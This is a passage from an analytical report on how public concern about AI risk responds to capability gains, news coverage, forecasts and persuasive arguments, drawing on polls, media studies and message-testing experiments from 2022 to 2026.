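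The ratings may be so low partly because people were comparing AI with living things. In the first Chinese experiment, participants didn't rate ants or chimpanzees, and those who had read nothing about robots rated robots 4.41 out of 7 for abilities such as planning and thought. The samples came from different studies, but the contrast suggests that people don't have a fixed idea of how much agency machines have.

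*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 42% agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Only 22% agreed that it could make the right decisions without human supervision. This figure mostly measures trust, because someone who believes that AI makes its own decisions, but makes them badly, would also have disagreed.

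In the same survey, 65% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, so at least 7% must have thought both that AI only follows orders and that it should be held responsible. Many of them may have been thinking of the company behind the AI. Eom and colleagues also found that 64% expected the use of AI in science and technology to "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". People can apparently worry about this blurred boundary and still doubt what AI can do by itself.

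These doubts may help explain why, in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, more Americans worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting alone. People who think AI only follows orders have good reason to worry about who gives the orders. If the experiments on autonomy are a guide, seeing AI systems act without instructions could frighten such people more than hearing that the systems had improved at mathematics.

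## How closely public attention follows what AI can do

People can't react to a new AI ability until they hear about it, and the news usually spreads in steps. A company releases a system, some people try it or watch a demonstration, journalists write about it, and readers tell other people. The news can stall at any of these steps, so public attention can lag years behind the technology. Attention can also jump when the technology has hardly changed.

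Since 2020, OpenAI had offered software that wrote fluent paragraphs, but mainly to developers. On 30 November 2022, it released ChatGPT, a chatbot on a free web page. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, reports that more than a million people used it in the first week and 100 million within two months. ChatGPT was better than OpenAI's earlier software, but the bigger change was that anyone could now use it.

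### From a launch to the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, more than six times as many. (The paper's abstract calls this a tenfold rise, which doesn't match its own figures.)

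The true increase may have been somewhat smaller. The researchers found the articles by searching Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", and no articles mentioned ChatGPT before its launch. Google may also favour recent articles. But the public's Google searches surged at the same time, so the way the researchers collected articles probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

The researchers studied what the articles said using frame semantics, which sorts sentences by the kind of situation they describe. For example, "Artists warn against AI-generated images" belongs to a frame called Warning, which has a speaker and a topic. Software labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

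The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380. If the share had stayed the same, there would still have been more than 300. Readers therefore came across more articles about danger mainly because there were more articles about AI.

The tone also changed. Two people read 400 sentences that contained a danger-related frame, half from before the launch and half from after. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 31% to 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% to 67.5% of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud. Vague threats that didn't indicate what AI might do also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the later sentences.

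At first, though, most of the news was about business. Karanouh counted headlines about AI in popular outlets, mostly American and European, and found 748 in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. She attributes the growth partly to a run of product launches, including a new version of Microsoft's search engine Bing in February. In the 7,989 headlines she collected up to late March, "Google" appeared 476 times and "stock" 396 times, but "job" only 172 times. Software that rates tone classed most of the headlines as positive or neutral.

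Swedish commentators also began to write more about AI, but seldom about extinction. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. The number of articles began to climb in January 2023. Of the 74, 31 argued about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 32 made no argument about risk. Only 11 were about long-term risks, including existential ones, and their number grew more slowly.

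University researchers wrote 31 of the articles. Politicians wrote 14, none of them about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles about long-term risk, so when the numbers are this small, a single person can account for a good part of a national debate.

Bruinsma and colleagues chose newspapers because of agenda-setting theory, which holds that the news media influence which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. They cite earlier Swedish research in which issues that received more coverage came to seem more important to the public over time, except for issues low on the media's agenda, where the research found no such effect. If the same is true of AI, several hundred articles a month could raise public attention considerably, while an occasional article about a new system may not raise it at all.

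### Waves set off by products and by warnings

The wave of public attention in 2014 and 2015 began with a warning, not with a product that the public could try. In the summer of 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that people might be unable to control a machine much smarter than they are. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, signed by Musk, Hawking and many AI researchers.

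Several studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage of AI began to rise steeply between 2014 and 2016. In one study, about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from the final year. The book and the letter can't have caused the whole rise, because AI was also achieving more. In March 2016, for example, a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

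AI coverage then seems to have fallen. Another study in the same review found that it declined after 2018 in American and British quality newspapers and technology media. OpenAI released two much improved language models in 2019 and 2020, but most people couldn't use them, so the public saw little of this progress.

A product started the wave of 2023. The number of headlines in Karanouh's study had more than tripled by February, before either of that year's two famous warnings. In the first, a letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter was also a response to a product, since OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable model, eight days earlier. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction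 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

These dates complicate the findings of Ryazanov and colleagues. The six months they studied after ChatGPT's launch include the pause letter and end the day after the statement on extinction. The Warning frame became up to three times as common in that period, probably in part because of the letter. The launches explain the large increase in news about AI, but warnings may explain much of the change in its tone.

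Bruinsma and colleagues describe another study, which found that news coverage of generative AI spiked around both major technical breakthroughs and policy debates. AI products and warnings about AI can also strengthen each other. Many people who read about the pause letter had used a chatbot, whereas readers of *Superintelligence* had to imagine the AI it described.

### Concern levelled off while AI improved

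Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results up to June 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a measure that can be used to compare these answers with capability growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI system would complete about half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The table uses METR's January estimates (2026) and, for the newest model, a lower limit from May. METR did not remeasure models from before 2023 with its current set of tasks.

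| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | A leading AI model at the time | Its 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | GPT-3 | No comparable estimate |
| December 2022 | 38% | GPT-3.5 | No comparable estimate |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| August 2024 | 51% | GPT-4o | About 5 minutes |
| June 2025 | 50% | o3 | 2 hours |
| June 2026 | 52% | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

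Concern rose 14 percentage points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over the same three years, the time horizon became more than 270 times as long.

Pew Research Center's wording was slightly different in 2021, but it asked the identical question in 2022 and 2023, so wording can't explain the jump in concern between those years. Concern also didn't jump immediately after ChatGPT's release. Pew's survey of 12–18 December 2022 began less than two weeks after the launch and found concern only a point higher than a year earlier. GPT-4, months of news and both warnings came between that survey and the next, and the survey dates can't show which of these mattered most.

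The time horizon is a rough measure. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. In March, METR also corrected a mistake that had affected its results. But errors of this size are small compared with a 270-fold increase.

AI has also improved steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

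The overall share of adults in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed level between 2023 and 2026 because two large changes cancelled each other out. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. It changed by only two or three points in the other two age groups.

Concern about jobs may explain why worry rose among young adults. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But it can't explain why worry fell among people aged 50 to 64, who also became slightly more pessimistic about jobs (from 69% to 72%). They may have got used to AI. Growth in AI capability alone wouldn't make one generation more worried and another less.

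Concern about extinction didn't rise either as AI became more capable. When YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, concern was slightly lower in June 2025 than in April 2023.

### Why concern stopped rising

This may be partly because Pew's question offers only three answers and doesn't measure how concerned people are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now very worried about AI would give the same answer both times, so the series wouldn't show that their worry had deepened.

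The total could still have risen, however, because 37% of adults in 2026 were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. If rapid progress had been alarming people in general, some of these adults should have moved to the more worried answer, as many young adults did.

A better explanation may be that news coverage doesn't closely follow test scores. METR published its measure in March 2025 with data going back to 2019, showing that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months. By February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the whole technology world as hanging on each update to METR's graph. But it also said AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, although a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at anything a reader would recognise.

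The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that enthusiasts took the graph as proof that machines would soon match skilled people, while worriers took it as a sign of the apocalypse. The graph, which MIT Technology Review called "the most misunderstood graph in AI", measures neither how many jobs AI could take nor how likely a machine takeover is.

Measurements seem to reach a general audience more easily when they come with a story. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment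 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

That estimate is uncertain and technical, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) still presented it to a general audience because it bore on whether AI could soon build better versions of itself. I. J. Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion is easier to discuss than statistical uncertainty.

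Ordinary users also don't see much of the progress. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, and they used them mostly to look for information. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People who only look things up would hardly notice a model getting better at those tasks.

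Wider use could even have kept concern lower, if trying a chatbot reassured millions of new users as it did the participants in the British experiment. But using AI doesn't reassure everyone, since concern has also grown among young adults.

The systems may also be less useful than their scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

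METR's newest results support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. The length of task that models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached roughly a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

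Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's graph predicted, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, people who see less progress than the graph shows are partly responding to the facts. Still, AI is improving at real work too. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI's programming agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

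People may also misjudge exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If an AI system can do one-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, it will be able to do eight-hour tasks after a year. Someone who expected another seven-hour gain in the second year would predict 15-hour tasks, but the system would be able to do 64-hour tasks.

This mistake could make people underestimate future AI, but it doesn't explain why concern stayed level while AI improved, because by the end of the second year they would have seen the 64 hours and been surprised. Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the measure. On Epoch's index, the best score rises by a similar number of points each year, so someone who thinks AI is improving steadily isn't making an obvious error.

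Two of these explanations fit the evidence best, that the public doesn't see the progress and that news coverage doesn't follow test scores. Together they would produce the pattern Pew found, a large rise when millions of people first used a capable chatbot and little change when later improvements showed up in specialists' tests.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs offered a more general reason for attention to fade. His five-stage issue-attention cycle describes how public interest in a problem rises suddenly and then declines while the problem remains.

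In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and alarms some experts, but most people pay no attention to it. For AI, this stage would include I. J. Good's essay and most of the fifty years after it.

The next stage is alarmed discovery, when a dramatic event makes the public notice the problem and people feel confident that society can solve it quickly if it tries hard enough. The spring of 2023 fits this fairly well. Americans had just discovered chatbots, and most supported the six-month pause in a YouGov poll, which may reflect confidence that the problem could be solved quickly.

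In the third stage, people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Downs stressed that many problems come from arrangements that benefit a lot of people. Traffic jams and smog, for example, came from cars that people liked driving. Slowing AI might mean giving up a useful assistant, some economic growth or, as many American politicians fear, a lead over China.

Interest then gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then, another problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and takes the attention away.

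In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, though interest occasionally returns. Organisations and laws created during the excitement often survive, and Downs thought a problem that had been through the cycle would get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

The cycle doesn't say how long each stage lasts, so almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit it. Downs also observed that conditions were often worse before the public discovered a problem than afterwards, which fits AI poorly. AI systems have become far more capable since the public discovered them, so any danger from them has probably grown.

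Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting or had stopped being so. AI roughly fits the first two conditions. It doesn't fit the third, because companies keep releasing new systems, some of which caused serious incidents in 2026, so journalists don't have to keep retelling the same story. Downs also expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than usual, because pollution was visible and threatened nearly everyone. Extinction would threaten everyone too, but people can't see the danger the way they can see pollution.

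### How often events need to happen

A simple model shows how the timing of events could affect public attention. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each event, such as a striking new product or a famous scientist's warning, adds 1 unit of attention, and attention halves every four weeks.

If attention halves every four weeks and events happen 26 weeks apart, only about 1% of the attention to one event (1 ÷ 2^6.5) remains when the next one happens. Each event therefore has to attract attention almost from nothing, however dramatic the last one was.

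If an event happens every four weeks and each adds one unit of attention, half of that unit is left when the next event arrives. Attention is 1 after the first event, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. Eventually it peaks near 2 just after each event and falls to about 1 just before the next. People keep thinking about the subject between events, even though the events don't get bigger.

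More generally, if an event happens every *T* weeks, attention eventually rises to 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−*T*/4)) just after each event and falls by one unit before the next. With weekly events, it would vary between about 5.3 and 6.3.

Now suppose that people get used to such events, which is called habituation, and each one adds 20% less attention than the one before. The second event adds 0.8, the third 0.64, and so on. The table compares attention just after each event, with and without habituation, for events four weeks apart.

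| Event | Week | Attention without habituation | Attention with habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 4 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 3rd | 8 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| 5th | 16 | 1.94 | 0.99 |
| 9th | 32 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| 13th | 48 | 2.00 | 0.18 |

With habituation, attention peaks at the second event and falls back by the fifth to its level just after the first. After 13 events in less than a year, it is more than four fifths below that level. Each event adds only 0.8 times as much attention as the one before, so any number of events can add no more than 5 units in total (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5).

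Bigger events can prevent this decline, but more frequent ones can't, because people get used to them sooner. If each event were 25% bigger than the last, the increase would exactly cancel the habituation, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Growing AI capability could in principle produce such events, but only if people noticed the growth.

The model leaves out at least two things that would help attention last. People may recover from habituation during a long quiet period, so the next event seems new again. They may also respond strongly to a new kind of event even if they are tired of the old kind. For example, someone who ignores the tenth announcement of a better chatbot may pay attention when her employer replaces her department with a chatbot.

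### Searches and news as a test

Existing data support only part of this pattern. Spikes in news about generative AI show that attention responds to events. The fall in coverage after 2018 shows that attention can decline while the technology improves, as both Downs and the model without frequent events would predict. But coverage could also have fallen because newspapers cut their technology reporting, or because editors turned to the pandemic in 2020. Neither finding shows that people respond less to each new event than to the last.

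Google searches seem a more direct measure of attention, because people choose what to look up. Ryazanov and colleagues show that searches for "ChatGPT" and "AI" surged after November 2022, but their data end in October 2023, too early to show much about habituation. Searches for "ChatGPT" are also a poor measure in later years, because many people type the name into Google just to open the chatbot. The number of searches could therefore keep rising long after people had stopped finding the technology remarkable.

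Researchers could avoid this problem by counting searches for phrases such as "AI extinction" or "will AI take my job", which people don't need to type to use a chatbot. They could then compare search volumes in the weeks after similar events, such as successive open letters or major OpenAI models. If habituation were strong, each rise in searches would be smaller than the one before. If the rises stayed equally large and faded equally fast, attention would depend mainly on how often such events happened.

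## Whether forecasts and arguments change minds

People who don't follow AI test scores could still listen to someone who predicts where the scores are heading. Forecasts and arguments are the main way to learn about a danger before it does any harm, and nobody could learn from human extinction after it happened. Researchers have tested what people think after reading a forecast, an argument or a set of headlines, and after spending an hour with an author who expects the worst.

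### Telling people when the jobs will go

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news release from Menon's university, UC Merced. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different year for the arrival of "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read nothing about dates. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and answered questions about how worried they were and which policies they wanted.

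Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think of distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. On this theory, losing a job in two years should worry people more than losing it in 36. But the abstract of their journal article, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss, and didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that hadn't, but wanted the same policies.

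The news release is confusing on this point. It opens with the claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 easier to believe. That is plausible, since the 2026 text described machines possibly replacing nurses in under three years. But each group had only about 600 people, so an effect of the same size could reach statistical significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another. The safest conclusion is that reading any forecast raised worry a little and the date made no clear difference.

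People also hardly changed their own estimates of when the jobs would disappear. Few came to expect that they would lose their job by 2026, so the experiment can't show how people would feel if they did expect it. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" and acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

People may revise those beliefs more readily when the news is good. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect work. It made them less concerned, though their response depended on what they had believed beforehand. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects, so the gap between the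 two fears isn't limited to the United States. Most people have probably heard many alarming forecasts about jobs, so one more may add little, but they may be surprised to learn that researchers are less alarmed.

### A short argument about extinction

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of arguments that AI threatens humanity. AI Impacts, a research group, asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, then showed each person one of eleven short arguments and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The arguments raised the average estimate, about 24%, by only 1.3 percentage points.

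One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's risk estimates, but American respondents rated it the third most compelling. This suggests that a rating of "compelling" is poor evidence that an argument has persuaded anyone.

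The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It included the claim that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader of the results pointed out that people may have moved towards that number. The median estimate in the poll was 11%, so most people would have taken the argument to mean that experts were less worried than they were themselves.

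In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. People also gave much lower estimates when they clicked on a range than when they entered a number. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", but these results give good reason to distrust any exact figure for the chance of extinction from a public survey.

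People report much bigger effects when asked directly whether a text has changed their mind. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Some may have said so only to be polite, and others may have become more worried without thinking the danger any more likely. AI Impacts' method of comparing answers before and after is the better test.

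### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections, including that language models might be well placed to understand human values because they learn from human data. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

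*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that attendees took on their phones at the start and end of the event. Attendees estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of the roughly 180 people present, 129 took the first survey and 113 took the second. Kestin and Soares could match the first and second answers of 89 people.

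The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this change looks larger only because the ranges are so wide. Altogether, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

The survey also used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

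People who had heard less about the subject beforehand moved further. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
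| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. We would expect the rest of the pattern if the arguments themselves had an effect, because they would be new to some people and familiar to others. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

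Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for everyone. Kestin and Soares think this shows that people were updating their beliefs instead of just becoming confused. The gain could also come from hearing one side of a difficult question from someone who has argued it for years.

The audience was far from typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5% and the mean was 16%, though that version left out the instruction to assume unimpeded development. In a national poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about priorities, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People who attend a talk with that title are presumably willing to believe it, so their answers can't show how the same talk would affect people who hadn't chosen to attend.

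The study had no control group. This matters less over an hour than it would over several months, because little else could have changed so many minds in that time. But without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice, sitting in a worried crowd or wanting to please the speaker. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left early because they were unimpressed. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, and Kestin ran the conversation.

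No one surveyed the audience again some weeks later, either. In the 2024 experiment with statements by a fictitious politician, the effects on policy views had disappeared after about two months.

### Why an hour may do more than a paragraph

Most people didn't change their answer in either the Harvard study (61%) or AI Impacts' main poll (65%). Among those who did change it in the Harvard study, almost five times as many raised their answer as lowered it. In the poll, the numbers were nearly equal, as would happen if many people had forgotten their first answer.

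Having time to raise objections may be part of the reason. Someone who reads a paragraph about dangerous machines may think that people could just switch them off, and has nobody to ask. At Harvard, Kestin raised common objections and Soares could answer them. In AI Impacts' first round, the counterarguments appeared without replies, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

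The hour-long format may also have mattered little. People who take online surveys often want to finish quickly, whereas the Harvard audience had come to listen. A paragraph by Soares might have persuaded that audience nearly as much as the full hour did.

If a talk had more applicants than seats, the organisers could test whether it changed minds by drawing lots for the seats, sending a transcript to half of those who missed out, and surveying everyone a month later. Comparing attendees with those who got nothing would show the effect of the talk on people who wanted to attend, and comparing attendees with the transcript group would show how much of that effect came from being there.

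### Which messages people say would make them act

Campaigns can't arrange for every voter to spend an hour with an author, so they look for messages that work in a sentence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

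The survey used maximum difference scaling to find messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Having to choose stops people from calling everything important, which is a common problem with polls about AI. Each respondent answered 15 questions and saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages each time. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

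Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest score. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

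The method shows which messages people prefer but not how strong any of them is. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must average zero, and some theme would finish last even if all 18 messages could draw large protests. With only three messages for each theme, one bad sentence can also lower a theme's score considerably. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The extinction theme might have scored higher with better-written messages, although for jobs and children the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

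Respondents didn't have to sign or send anything, and in the 2024 experiment with Change.org petitions, few of those who said they would sign did so. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, so the strongest message in the test might lead to more retraining than protest.

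The paper comes from people who want to run campaigns and who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The summary in Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that worry about everyday harms can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks. The authors take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to find that warnings about it fail, but they did have a stake in finding that another kind of campaign would work.

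Seismic also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, so its low priority isn't limited to Americans. When asked about AI, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

Other campaign research also favours messages about jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though no other issue had gained as much in a year. In the firm's tests of more than a thousand political videos, populist ones about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. An example script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and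 promises everyone affected a new job, health care and a secure home.

That forecast is at least as alarming as the ones Menon and Zhang used, which didn't change people's policy views. The results aren't directly comparable, because Blue Rose measured support for a party rather than worry or policy views. Its videos also told people who was to blame and whom to vote for, which a forecast by unnamed experts doesn't do. If AI stays low among voters' priorities because they lack political choices on it, that information could matter more than the forecast's date.

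### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they defend themselves, for example by dismissing the message and holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a machine takeover.

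By its own account, the paper infers all this from research on other subjects. Its own results don't fit the first reason well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet that theme did better than extinction. If people simply turned away from death, messages about children should have failed too, because they reminded people in the focus groups of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots.

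Exponential growth bias can explain why people don't see the urgency of existential risk from AI. But the same bias should also weaken warnings about jobs, since the most severe ones depend on AI continuing to improve quickly, yet jobs still came first.

The missing link to the self is a better explanation. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, and most adults can imagine losing a job. But this explanation works only if "the self" includes other people. Messages about children came second even among respondents without children, and respondents over 65 with adult children were among the most responsive to messages about jobs.

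The paper also addresses a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though nuclear war may seem as remote and terrible as a machine takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a good reply, but it makes precedent more important than personal relevance, because most Americans who watched the film had never been bombed.

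Google searches offer some evidence that concrete cases matter. Trippenbach and colleagues plotted searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025. These peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but stayed extremely low overall. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of particular deaths. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. His death seems to have led more people to look for information about regulation than the 2023 warning from hundreds of experts did. But search figures are volatile, as the paper notes, and three or four spikes can't establish a rule.

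Writers could also try to connect distant risks to readers' own lives. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people imagine how a policy would affect them personally, which made distant risks feel closer. But some participants in its study of science funding focused on their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Nobody has tried the tool on extinction, where every reader would face the same predicament.

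### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often worry that extinction warnings attract too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first takes resources and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. Some critics add that the warnings benefit technology companies, because regulators busy with a future superintelligence have less time for the companies' current products.

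The British House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also argues that fear of extinction in rich countries can leave people there ignorant of suffering already happening elsewhere.

The objection makes sense if people have limited attention. But attention to one danger from AI could also displace attention to something unrelated, such as transport policy, or lead people to look harder at AI's other dangers. Settling the question requires evidence, and for most of 2023 both sides argued without it.

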